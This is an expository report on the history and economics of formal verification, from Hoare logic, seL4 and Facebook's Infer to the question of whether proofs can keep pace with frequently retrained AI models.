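# Whether formal methods can keep pace with machine-learning development, and how they should adapt

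## What formal methods prove, and what changes in machine learning

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, designing and checking computer systems. In their simplest use, engineers write a precise description of a system before they build it. The most demanding use is formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a stated requirement for every input and condition the requirement covers. Makers of chips and aircraft use formal methods routinely because faults in their products are expensive or deadly. The methods are poorly suited to machine learning, in which a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from a programmer's instructions. A proof holds only for one fixed version of a system, and the leading AI companies now replace their products every few weeks. Whether formal methods can keep pace depends on what a proof covers and on what changes when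 a product is replaced. A seven-line program can show what a proof covers.

### A program that passes its tests

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating with the half that remains.

```
low = 0;  high = length(list) - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2
    if list[mid] == wanted: return mid
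    if list[mid] < wanted:  low = mid + 1
    else:                   high = mid - 1
return "not there"
```

The software engineer Joshua Bloch wrote such a routine for the standard library of the Java language, where it ran for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) traces the failure to the line that computes `mid`. Java's ordinary integers stop at $2^{31}-1$, or 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. In a list of 1.5 billion entries with the wanted item near the end, the first pass checks position 749,999,999 and moves `low` up to 750,000,000. On the second pass, `low + high` should be 2,249,999,999, but it wraps round to −2,044,967,297. The program halves this number, tries to read an entry at a negative position, and crashes. This never happens with fewer than about a billion entries, so nearly any ordinary test passes.

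Proving a program correct requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. For the faulty line, it might be: whenever $0 \le low \le high$, the result satisfies $low \le mid \le high$. It also requires a *model*, a mathematical description of how the program runs, including its arithmetic. If the model's whole numbers have no upper limit, the *proof* takes one line, since $2 \cdot low \le low + high \le 2 \cdot high$, and halving everything gives the claim. That proof is valid, but the program is still broken because Java's integers have only 32 bits. In a model with 32-bit integers, the proof fails at its first step because `low + high` can be negative.

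People make mistakes in such arguments, so the last ingredient, the *checker*, is software. Levent Erkok's SBV, a library that passes such questions to automatic solvers, includes this line among its worked examples. The solver finds a counterexample in which `low` and `high` both equal 2,147,483,647, which gives a midpoint of −1. (No Java list is quite that long, but the check concerns only this line under the stated condition. The realistic crash is the list of 1.5 billion entries.) For the repaired line, `low + (high - low) / 2`, the solver finds no overflow and proves the midpoint right for every permitted pair of values. There are more than two billion billion such pairs, too many to test one by one.

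Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contains a version of the program that Bentley had both proved correct and tested, and it has the same bug. Bentley described the faulty line as setting the midpoint to the average of the two ends, rounded down, which is true for whole numbers of unlimited size. Bloch concluded that proof is no substitute for testing. That seems right, but it also seems right that the proof used the wrong model of integers, and that a mechanical checker using 32-bit integers would have rejected it.

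### Sound and complete

Some checkers are proof assistants, in which a person writes the proof and a small trusted core of software checks each step. Others search for a proof automatically. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, treat soundness as a requirement for all of them. A *sound* verifier never declares a false property proved. A tool that declared a property proved after running ten tests would be unsound, because the property could still fail on an untested input. Soundness alone doesn't make a tool useful, since a tool that answered "don't know" to every question would be sound.

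A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Completeness is harder to achieve. Rice's theorem, a result in logic, implies that no tool can decide automatically, for every program, whether it is correct. A toolmaker therefore has to give up full automation, restrict the programs the tool handles, or accept incompleteness. Incompleteness usually leads to false alarms. Say a program computes `y = x - x` for some `x` between 0 and 10. An analyser that tracks only the range of each value concludes that `y` lies between −10 and 10, which is true but too imprecise to prove that `y` is zero. This loss of precision can be acceptable in practice. Urban and Miné report that Astrée, an analyser for aircraft software that uses approximations of this general kind, handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms.

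### What a guarantee is attached to

Change any of three things and a proof may stop applying, even though nothing in the proof was wrong.

First, a proof applies only to the exact artefact it describes. Under DO-178C, the standard for certifying aircraft software, a proof about source code does not count for the compiled program unless the compilation has its own certification. Bloch ran into a smaller version of this problem. One of the repairs in the 2006 post was for C. It looked reasonable, but a reader later pointed out that it was not guaranteed to work, because the C standard leaves the result of an overflowing signed addition undefined. Bloch corrected it in 2008.

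The specification also covers only what somebody thought to write down. A proof that `mid` stays in range does not show that the search finds the wanted item or finds it quickly.

The last is the set of assumptions about the environment, which the binary search illustrates best. Bloch recalls that a list of a billion entries was inconceivable in the 1980s, but by 2006 such lists were common at Google. Although the program had not changed, its unstated assumption about list size no longer held. Aircraft software engineers deal with this by using one tool to prove the assumptions of another. Urban and Miné describe a chain in which Frama-C, a tool for proving individual functions, assumes that there are no invalid memory references, and CompCert, a formally verified compiler, assumes that the source code has no undefined behaviour. Astrée then establishes both by analysing the whole program.

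### The same code, a different program

All three supports move in machine learning, and the artefact moves in an unfamiliar way. A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps applied to an input, and the numbers used in those steps, the *weights*, come out of training. Consider a toy network with one input and four weights:

$$f(x) = v_1 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x) + v_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$$

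ReLU, a common building block, is the function $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -1$, $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = 1$, the network computes the absolute value of $x$. If $v_2$ is changed to −1, it returns $x$ unchanged. The two networks have identical source code, but only the first has the property that its output is never negative.

The source code of ordinary software largely determines its behaviour. Experts misread Bloch's line for years, but the fault was visible in the code, and fixing it meant editing that line. In a neural network, the source code specifies little more than the order of the arithmetic, and the rest depends on the weights. A reader can still work out by hand what a network with four weights does, but nobody can do this with billions of weights, and no single line contains the fault when such a network behaves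 wrongly.

Each retraining produces a new artefact, even when no programmer has touched the code. A new architecture may also introduce new *operators*, the kinds of arithmetic step from which the network is built. A verifier's sound rule for ReLU does not by itself provide a rule for a new operator. The tasks also change, often after release, and the specification and the environment change with them.

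### How often it changes

The launch dates below for Anthropic's Claude models come from the company's *Release notes* and, for the two latest models, from the announcements *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Model | Release in 2026 | Days since the previous model in its line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 73 |
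| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | first of its line |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |

OpenAI moved at least as fast that autumn. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September. On 22 September, within hours of Opus 5.5, it released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later. *Last Week in AI #345* (Last Week in AI, 2026) covered it as one of five new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, counted 14 flagship models from the two companies in the 265 days to 22 September, or one every 19 days. This figure is rough because people differ on what counts as a flagship.

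Customers move to new models quickly. According to figures from the web-hosting company Vercel, reported by Cawley (2026) in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, the half-life of a model in use is six weeks, and most AI traffic goes to models less than two months old. By those figures, a guarantee that arrives three months after a launch would apply to a model that most users have left.

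A new version number does not by itself show what changed in the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2026 for Fable 5 and June 2026 for Fable 5.1, which is some evidence of retraining. Anthropic's launch notes describe abilities and prices but not the operators in the architecture, so the table gives a fair idea of how often weights change but almost none of how often operators do.

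A model's uses change between launches. On 7 July 2026, with no new model that day, Anthropic gave Claude tools to send email, manage calendars and alter files through its link to Microsoft 365, which until then had only searched and read. This made a requirement such as "never send a message outside the company without approval" important for that link, where it had previously had little to apply to.

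### The model and the software around it

Much of the argument about "verifying AI" fails to distinguish the learned model, including its weights, from the ordinary software around it. That software trains and runs the model, filters its inputs and outputs, and controls which of its actions take effect.

Anthropic's top models show how much a product can differ from its underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable's safeguards flag a cybersecurity request, the system by default sends it to the older Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. A theorem about Fable's weights would therefore not cover everything a Fable user receives. Anthropic also adjusted Fable 5's biology safeguards after release so that they would flag fewer harmless requests, which altered the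 product without requiring any change to the model.

Existing tools also fit some of these targets better than others. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, which came from a British and Japanese project on self-driving vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) gave one set of recommendations for proofs about learned models and another for analysing the conventional code that supports them. Verifiers usually proved that no small change to one given input alters the network's decision. Bloomfield and colleagues thought this offered no support for claims about the safety of a whole vehicle, and that some vision systems might be impossible to verify against the properties that matter. For example, nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian to put into the specification. They showed that existing analysis tools could build confidence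 in the surrounding code. But much of that code was in Python, for which they found no analyser with a formal basis, and they advised companies to consider rewriting safety-critical parts in another language.

A proof about the code around a model can remain valid when the model is replaced. If a small program checks every braking command before it reaches the brakes, a theorem about that program may hold whichever network issues the commands, as long as the command format and the assumptions about the car do not change. It does not establish whether the network recognises a child in the road. Proofs about ordinary software, even software as large as the seL4 operating-system kernel, are therefore weak evidence that anyone can verify a learned model. Failure to verify a learned model is also no reason to leave the code around it unproved.

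### Three ways to measure keeping pace

"Keeping pace" is too vague to test against evidence, so this report splits it into three quantities. The split is original to this report, and the names are not standard terms in the field.

*Coverage delay* is the time between the appearance of a technique or architecture and the first sound verifier for it. It measures whether toolmakers keep up with new operators. The delay can be short even when the tools are very weak, since the first verifier for an architecture may handle only toy examples.

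The *size gap* is the ratio of the size of the largest systems in use to that of the largest about which anyone can prove a useful property. If companies deploy networks with a trillion weights and verifiers can handle networks with at most a million, the gap is a million to one. The property has to be useful because a trivial one, such as that the output is always a list of numbers, can be proved at almost any size. A fair comparison over the years has to hold the property roughly fixed.

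*Re-verification time* is the time needed to restore a guarantee after the system has changed, and it is meaningful only relative to the interval between changes. Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after Fable 5.1. If a proof about Fable 5.1 had taken 30 days, Anthropic could have delayed the release by 30 days, or released the model immediately and had a guarantee for the last 39 days before Fable 5.2. A proof that took 70 days would have been finished after Fable 5.2 came out.

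The interval can be much shorter for the software around the model. One early tester of Opus 5.5 used it to complete a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day, which Anthropic estimates would have taken an engineering team weeks. Any proofs about the old code would have needed repair equally quickly.

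## 1969–2020: how slowly proof spread

People have argued over whether proofs can survive changes to a program for almost as long as they have tried to prove programs correct. In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces the subject to articles by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967, and the British computer scientist Tony Hoare in October 1969. Hoare also made an economic forecast in his article, so it is a good starting point for measuring how slowly proof spread.

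### Hoare's programme

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proposed to reason about programs as Euclid had reasoned about geometry, from a few axioms. The basic statement is written $P\,\{Q\}\,R$. It means that if $P$ is true before program $Q$ runs, and $Q$ finishes, then $R$ is true afterwards. The worked example divides $x$ by $y$ through repeated subtraction:

```
r = x;  q = 0
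while y <= r:
    r = r - y;  q = q + 1
```

When the program divides $x = 17$ by $y = 5$, `r` goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while `q` counts from 0 to 3. The proof uses the equation $x = r + y \cdot q$, which holds at the start, when $r = x$ and $q = 0$. Each pass through the loop preserves it, because $(r - y) + y(q + 1) = r + y \cdot q$. The loop ends only when $r$ is smaller than $y$, so at that point $q$ is the quotient and $r$ the remainder. Hoare's formal version takes twelve lines. The proof doesn't show that the loop ends, and if $y$ is zero the loop runs forever. Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program finishes.

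The paper even covers integer overflow, the fault that later broke Bloch's binary search. It lists three things a machine may do when a number grows too large: abandon the program, stay at the largest value, or wrap round. A proof that depends on one of these behaviours should include it as a condition.

Hoare expected rising costs to win programmers over to proof. Testing already took more than half the time of a typical project, and errors found after release often cost still more. Proof would also make programs easier to change. If every subroutine had a proved statement of what it does, a programmer could replace it with any other that met the same statement, without redoing the rest of the proof. He acknowledged that proof would be hard even for very able programmers and might suit only simple designs, and that the rules did not yet cover files, fractions or programs running in parallel.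 In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled expecting no widespread industrial use of proof before he retired, which he did in 1999, thirty years after the original paper.

### The case against

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that program verification was "bound to fail". They began with mathematics, where they held that a theorem earns trust because other mathematicians read the proof, retell it in their own terms, generalise it and use the result. Formal deduction, they said, plays almost no part in this. Publication does not guarantee that a proof is right. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw.

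They next argued that program proofs can never go through such a process because nobody will read them. Mathematicians are eager to tell each other about a new proof, they said, but program proofs are long and shallow. They imagined a verifier producing a 20,000-line proof for a 300-line program, and argued that such a proof, without readers, couldn't give anyone confidence.

They also doubted the specifications. Users' requirements are informal, so somebody has to translate them into a formal specification, and no proof covers that translation. The specification for a working system is often about as long as the program. Their extreme case was the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

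Supporters of verification hoped to scale up from small algorithms to large systems. De Millo and colleagues denied that large systems consist of small algorithms, and saw no reason why a big verification should be the sum of many small ones. They cited an estimate that more than half the code in a production system deals with user interfaces and error messages, code they considered unverifiable by definition.

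De Millo and colleagues' premise about change bears most directly on machine learning. They argued that the specification of an algorithm can stay fixed for centuries, but the specifications of real systems "vary daily or hourly". A sufficiently devoted researcher might spend two or three years verifying a significant program if it were sure not to change, but working programs do change. They saw no reason to believe that a proof could carry over even to a program one line different, or that verifying the changed program would be any easier than verifying the original.

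De Millo and colleagues doubted that anyone could build a fully automatic verifier. They thought its approval would be dangerous if someone did, because programmers who believe a program cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verified programs, had already left out provisions for handling run-time errors because they expected none. De Millo and colleagues wanted programmers to aim for reliability, as bridge builders do, rather than perfection.

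### The replies

The journal printed readers' letters that November. Pomerantz and Glazer (1979), in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, simply applauded, and most other correspondents agreed. Richard Hill of the market-research company A.C. Nielsen preferred a program with two bugs now to a perfect one next year. He also cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48 per cent of their staff hours maintaining and enhancing software. Emergency fixes and routine debugging made up only 17 per cent of that work, or about 8 per cent of all staff hours, while enhancements that users had requested took 19 per cent of all staff hours. Even a perfect proof that a program met its original requirements would therefore have saved these organisations rather little work.

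Leslie Lamport, who later won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, took the other side. In a letter, he compared programmers who rely on testing to geometers before Euclid, who could only test a theorem on a few diagrams. He called an unproved program a conjecture. He was willing to accept the human standard of proof that mathematicians use, as long as programmers met it.

The most detailed reply came from W. D. Maurer, a verification researcher, who called the claim about change a fallacy. A careless change to one line can wreck a correct program, but a programmer who makes a careful change, with an argument for why the result still works, starts from a proof that mostly still applies. Whatever was proved about the untouched subroutines still holds. Maurer expected the change in the proof to be bigger than the change in the program, "but not that much bigger". On readability, he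 pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. He largely conceded the point about specifications, since a verified program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 if its specification didn't forbid it.

The reply on readability became much stronger once computers could check long proofs, because a proof does not need a patient human reader if a small, trusted program can check every step. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, listed machine-checked proofs of the prime number theorem and the four-colour theorem, and of the correctness of hardware components, optimising compilers and parts of operating systems. The social process of checking proofs had also run into trouble in mathematics. Referees spent three years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres,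 and reported that they believed it but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then began a project to check it by computer. Asperti and colleagues still agreed with De Millo that writing proofs and programs is a social activity, and wanted proof tools to support it.

This defeats the premise about readers but does much less to refute the premise about specifications, because a checker can confirm only that a program matches the specification it is given. On change, Maurer offered an argument but no measurements. Decades later, when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the original paper for an anthology of 46 classic papers, a colleague accused it of "polemical overreach", according to *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton, 2019), an essay by one of the paper's three authors.

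### Why software worked anyway

In 1995 Hoare wrote that researchers in formal methods, "and I was the most mistaken among them", had predicted a grateful reception once programs became large and critical. Programs had since become both, but industry had mostly not adopted the methods. He attributed nearly all software failures to poor requirements analysis or poor management, and concluded that "the world just does not suffer significantly" from the kind of problem the research was meant to solve.

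A year later, Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, tried to explain this. He cited Donald MacKenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on computers. Software errors accounted for only ten or so, mostly through wrong radiotherapy doses. Telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code that received thousands of updates a year. Engineers had achieved this reliability with strict reviews, testing, debugging and generous safety margins, much as in other industries.

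Hoare compared bugs to two kinds of mosquito, a vicious kind that bites at once and a gentle kind that hardly ever bites. Customers use software in predictable ways, so the vicious bugs show up early and programmers remove them. If users of a mature system still report 100 new errors a year, each so rare that it would recur only once in 5,000 years, the system must contain roughly 100 × 5,000, or half a million, such errors. Fixing 100 a year would remove only a fifth of them in a thousand years, so it is cheaper to leave them alone.

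Programmers also made software more reliable by adding safety margins. They checked for conditions they believed impossible, and telephone systems ran programs that looked for implausible records and reset them to safe values. In one kind of system, these checks lengthened the time between crashes from hours to months. Losing an occasional call this way is acceptable in a telephone network, but Hoare noted that nobody would recommend treating air traffic control data the same way.

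Research on proof had still helped indirectly, by supplying the reasons for avoiding jumps in programs, checking data types automatically and hiding the internals of one module from another. Most of those ideas had taken about twenty years to reach practice, and Hoare thought this delay healthy. He argued that companies that rushed to adopt unfinished research would suffer if it failed, and that even if it succeeded, they could lose to rivals who had waited for a better version.

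Deaths are a narrow measure of harm, and Hoare's explanation also depends on users who are not trying to break anything. Attackers look for the paths that ordinary customers never take, so they can exploit errors that cause little trouble in normal use. By 2009 Hoare thought that this had changed the market. Fatal accidents had never created the demand for proof that people expected. After a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, managers ordered more testing. Hackers finally got the industry's attention, with attacks that cost an estimated $4 billion each time they shut down commerce. Hoare also noted that programming errors cost tens of billions of dollars a year, most of it borne by users in small but frequent amounts rather than by the companies that made the software.

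### A bug that the manufacturer paid for

Chipmakers had stronger reasons to use formal methods, because they cannot easily repair a chip after selling it. Some hardware companies were already using these methods in the 1980s. The British firm Inmos used them to develop the part of its T800 processor that does arithmetic with fractions (the floating-point unit), and finished significantly sooner as a result. But most companies still checked their designs mainly by simulation.

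In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. An affected chip computed 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The Pentium estimated each new part of the quotient from a table that was missing five entries. Most divisions didn't use those entries, so ordinary tests passed. Intel first argued that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, an argument close to Hoare's about gentle bugs. Customers were not persuaded, and Intel offered free replacements and took a $475 million charge.

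The tools to catch this error already existed. In 1986 Randal Bryant of Carnegie Mellon University had published an efficient way for computers to compare logical formulas using binary decision diagrams. After the scandal he showed that Intel could have used them to find the bad table entries and even to generate a correct table. A complete divider was still too large for the method, but checking one stage was enough. Intel's competitor AMD brought in the developers of the ACL2 theorem prover, who proved the division program of its K5 chip correct in 1995. Intel built its own verification teams, and by 2009 its engineers reported that formal verification had replaced much of the conventional testing of the Core i7's arithmetic core.

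In this case, a method had been available for eight years without being adopted, and adoption began within months of a large financial loss. It helped that the property was unusually easy to specify, since everyone agrees on what division should return and the specification is stable.

### Products that came before their models

For other kinds of hardware, nobody had a precise description to prove anything against. Suppose two processors share the variables `x` and `y`, both initially zero. Processor A writes 1 to `x` and then reads `y`, while processor B writes 1 to `y` and then reads `x`. The later read comes after both writes, so at least one processor should read a 1. On an ordinary PC, both can read 0, because each processor briefly holds its write in a private buffer that the other cannot read.

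A proof that assumed a single agreed order of events could be logically valid but still wrong about how the machine behaved, like the proof of binary search that assumed unlimited integers. Companies had sold Intel-compatible multiprocessors since about 1990, with manuals that described these effects ambiguously. In 1999 Linux developers argued for weeks over whether they could release a lock with a plain write instead of a slower instruction, until an Intel engineer told them they could. Peter Sewell's group at Cambridge wrote a mathematical model based on the manufacturers' documents, then found that real processors behaved in ways the model did not allow. The group published a corrected model, x86-TSO, in 2009 and one for IBM's Power processors in 2011. In 2009 Hoare called this use of axioms by hardware designers the latest response to the 1969 appeal.

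Low demand for proof explains only part of this delay of nearly twenty years. Programmers wanted to know what the chips would do, but manufacturers could sell processors without a precise model of their behavior, and discovering one took experiments on the chips as well as mathematics.

Aviation regulators took about as long to settle their rules. The 1992 edition of the avionics software standard mentioned formal methods as an alternative that each applicant would have to justify. Airbus replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs on the A380, which first flew in 2005. The supplement DO-333, which set out how a company could count formal analysis towards certification, did not appear until December 2011. It required the company to show that the method was sound. The supplement made Airbus's practice easier to repeat, because a company could now know in advance which tests a proof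 would replace and calculate the savings.

Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, finds this history encouraging. Certification processes in aeronautics, railways and nuclear power now recommend formal methods, and Terrier, a research director at the French laboratory CEA List, compares today's doubts about applying them to AI with the doubts of the 1980s. He also points out a difference that weakens the comparison. Engineers in those industries can trace each value in a program back to a written requirement, but nobody can generally do this for a neural network.

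### What seL4 cost, and what its changes cost

The best measurements of the work a full proof takes come from seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. In 2009, a team at the Australian research centre NICTA completed its main proof, which shows that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, proving it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work per line of code.

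Gerwin Klein and colleagues on the seL4 team reported that about nine of the 20 person-years went into reusable tools and methods, and eleven into the proof itself. They expected the next similar kernel to need about six. While verifying the C code, they found 144 defects, compared with 16 found through earlier testing and use. The team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly were correct, and the proof covered only a single processor core, which avoided the memory problem described above.

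Even the original proof effort would be acceptable if a kernel stayed fixed for decades. The table gives Klein and colleagues' experience with changes made during the project, which comes close to directly testing what De Millo and Maurer argued about in 1979.

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Cost of updating the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A system call that combines existing calls | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
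| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of existing prototype code changed, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities, a new kind of permission for answering messages | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |

Re-verifying a local optimisation takes little effort, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. So De Millo and colleagues were wrong that a proof cannot carry over to a slightly different program, and Maurer was right about the simple cases. Reply capabilities fit Maurer's view less well. Adding them changed very little code but took about 17 per cent as much effort as the original proof, because they broke assumptions that the team had relied on throughout the kernel. The number of lines changed is a poor guide to re-verification time, which depends more on how many parts of the proof rely on the changed code.

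Twelve people would need a month to supply one person-year of work even if they could divide it perfectly, and proof work rarely divides that well. That leaves little slack when a new AI model comes out every two months. At the seL4 rate, an initial full proof of the 680,000 lines of code that one tester of Claude Opus 5.5 migrated in under a day would take about 1,560 person-years. This estimate may be too low, because it assumes that effort grows in proportion to the amount of code. In a 2015 study of large Isabelle projects, including seL4, Daniel Matichuk and colleagues found that the size of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement to be proved.

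CompCert, the verified C compiler, took less work than seL4. Xavier Leroy reported in 2009 that it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant now called Rocq. About 14 per cent of those lines described the compiler itself and 76 per cent were proof, or between five and six lines of proof for each line of compiler. The comparison with seL4 needs care because Leroy wrote the compiler in the proof assistant's own language, which is far easier to reason about than C code full of pointers. A compiler's requirements are also fairly stable, since the C language changes about once a decade.

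CompCert's proof held up against outside testing. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. In about six years of processor time on CompCert, they found a few errors in parts that the proof did not cover, but none in the verified middle of the compiler, where every other compiler they tested had errors.

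### What users and experts reported

Such projects show what a determined team can do, but surveys give a better picture of everyone else. In 2009 Jim Woodcock and colleagues surveyed 62 industrial projects that had used formal methods. Respondents reported better quality in 92 per cent of cases. Among those who could judge the effect on time, three times as many reported savings as delays, and for costs the ratio was five to one. These results are better than the reputation of formal methods for slowness would suggest, but the survey covered people who had already chosen them, many of whom had no figures for time or cost, and projects that gave up on formal methods were less likely to be included. Most of the projects also stopped well short of a full proof of the code. Woodcock and colleagues considered the tools too immature and the evidence on costs too thin to convince many managers.

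Two surveys from 2020 covered obstacles more directly. Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler surveyed 216 people in industry and academia who worked on critical systems. Respondents intended to use formal methods more than they had before, but found them hard to use. The main problems were scaling to large systems, skills and education. Hubert Garavel and colleagues asked 130 formal-methods experts 30 questions. About seven in ten said engineers' lack of training limited industrial adoption, and large majorities also named poorly maintained academic tools and a bad fit with how companies develop products.

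Experts in formal methods may be too quick to blame other people's education. An engineer who declines to learn a difficult technique may have judged correctly that it would not be worth the effort. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither sample represents software companies in general.

### Slow proof or few buyers

Accounts of current use also differ. Terrier describes formal methods as very well integrated into the development of critical systems, while Kleppmann considers them uncommon in industry, even among engineers who work on medical devices and aircraft. They disagree partly because Terrier includes automatic analysis and Kleppmann is referring to full proofs. Kleppmann says use is low because, for most systems, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and users bear much of the cost of the bugs anyway.

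Lack of demand doesn't fully explain why proof spread slowly, because the technology also limited what customers could get. Some who were willing to pay did get proofs quickly. The operator of Paris's driverless metro line 14, which opened in 1998, got about 86,000 lines of safety software that its supplier had developed with proof from the start, and AMD had its division program proved within a year of Intel's embarrassment over its own division bug. But seL4's funders paid for years of work by specialists and still got only a small kernel. Twenty years earlier they would probably have got less at any price. Methods for reasoning about pointers were poor then, and Hoare estimated that faster computers and better algorithms had together made automatic proof a trillion times more powerful between 1969 and 2009.

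Weak tools probably held proof back in the first decades, and its price probably mattered more from the 1990s onwards. The small number of buyers reflected demand at that price. The record therefore doesn't show that proof must always take years, and it gives some reason to expect wider use if the cost falls. Amazon and Facebook later tested that expectation on code that changed every day, and AI systems that write proofs have since provided another test.

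Reducing the work of proof would not remove the problem that reply capabilities exposed. Maurer's saving depends on parts of the program staying the same. Retraining a neural network usually changes nearly all its weights at once, so there may be no unchanged subroutine whose proof an engineer can keep.

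## 2011–2025: proof tools for code that changes daily

In *Lightweight formal methods* (1996), Jackson and Wing of Carnegie Mellon proposed that engineers formalise only part of a system and leave the analysis to software. They estimated that a proof costs about ten times as much as a specification, and noted that many projects could not afford even the specification. The paper's title is now the usual name for such partial use, in which engineers give up full proof for speed, automation or ease of upkeep.

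Jackson and Wing saw four ways to reduce the work. Engineers could write in a less expressive specification language that tools could analyse. They could model only the details risky enough to justify the effort. For a large system, they could write several partial specifications instead of a complete one, although nobody understood well how to combine them. And they could accept an analysis that finds errors reliably but cannot produce proofs, since most specifications contain errors.

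Critics objected that this reduces analysis to testing, because a clean report no longer means the system is correct. Jackson and Wing replied that the bigger problem with testing is how many bugs it misses. Ordinary tests sample a tiny share of the possible cases, while a *model checker* explores every state a model of the system can reach. This reply is convincing for an engineer who wants to find bugs, but less so for a customer who needs to know that none remain.

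### Rechecking only what changed

Facebook was a hard place to try formal methods because its programmers made thousands of changes a day to codebases of tens of millions of lines. In 2013 it bought a start-up whose analysis tool, Infer, examines programs without running them. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) explains how Infer keeps up with the changes.

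Infer analyses one procedure at a time and computes a *summary* of what each one needs beforehand and what may be true afterwards. This is close to Hoare's $P\,\{Q\}\,R$, except that the tool works out $P$ and $R$ itself. Infer found one bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Line 2778 of a file calls a procedure that calculates a date, and line 2780 reads the result. The date procedure sometimes returns nothing because of a failure several calls further down. Its summary includes that possibility, so Infer can report that line 2780 may crash without analysing the lower procedures again. The Infer team reported 15 bugs to OpenSSL's developers, who fixed them all.

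Summaries also save work after a change. If a programmer edits the code around line 2780, the summary of the date procedure still holds. If the programmer edits the date procedure and its summary stays the same, its callers are unaffected. Infer automates the saving that Maurer predicted in 1979. It usually takes 15 to 20 minutes to check a change, while checking a whole app can take more than an hour.

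Facebook's other main analyser, Zoncolan, relies more on raw speed. It follows untrusted data, such as text typed by a user, through more than 100 million lines of server code to check whether that data can reach anything sensitive. A full analysis takes less than 30 minutes on one 24-core server. Running it on every change can mean analysing a trillion lines a day.

### When programmers see the report

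Infer's first deployment at Facebook failed. The team ran it every night on the whole Android codebase, looked through the results, and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20 per cent of the reports were false alarms. The team then had Infer comment on each proposed change during code review, when programmers were already discussing it. The fix rate rose to over 70 per cent, though the analysis and the rate of false alarms were the same.

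This surprised Facebook's developers less than it surprised the Infer team. They explained that a report about old code forces a programmer to stop one task and remember another, and that it often reaches somebody who no longer works on that code. A comment on a new change goes to the programmer who just wrote the code.

This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the two sets of reports covered different kinds of bugs. The few nightly reports concerned bugs already in the app, some of which may have been there for years without bothering anybody, while the reports at code review covered only bugs that a change had just introduced. Some of the difference may come from the kind of bug rather than the timing of the report, but a jump from near zero to 70 per cent is hard to explain that way alone. By 2019, Facebook's developers had resolved more than 100,000 issues that Infer had flagged.

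Peter O'Hearn, one of Infer's creators, generalised from this experience. His *Continuous Reasoning* (2018) uses that term for formal reasoning that follows a codebase as programmers change it. In his account, the tool should run automatically on each change and give its answer while the programmer is still working on it, within the low tens of minutes, even in a codebase of millions of lines. His *Formal Methods at Scale* contrasts "pay as you go" verification with the older practice of writing full specifications and proofs before getting any benefit.

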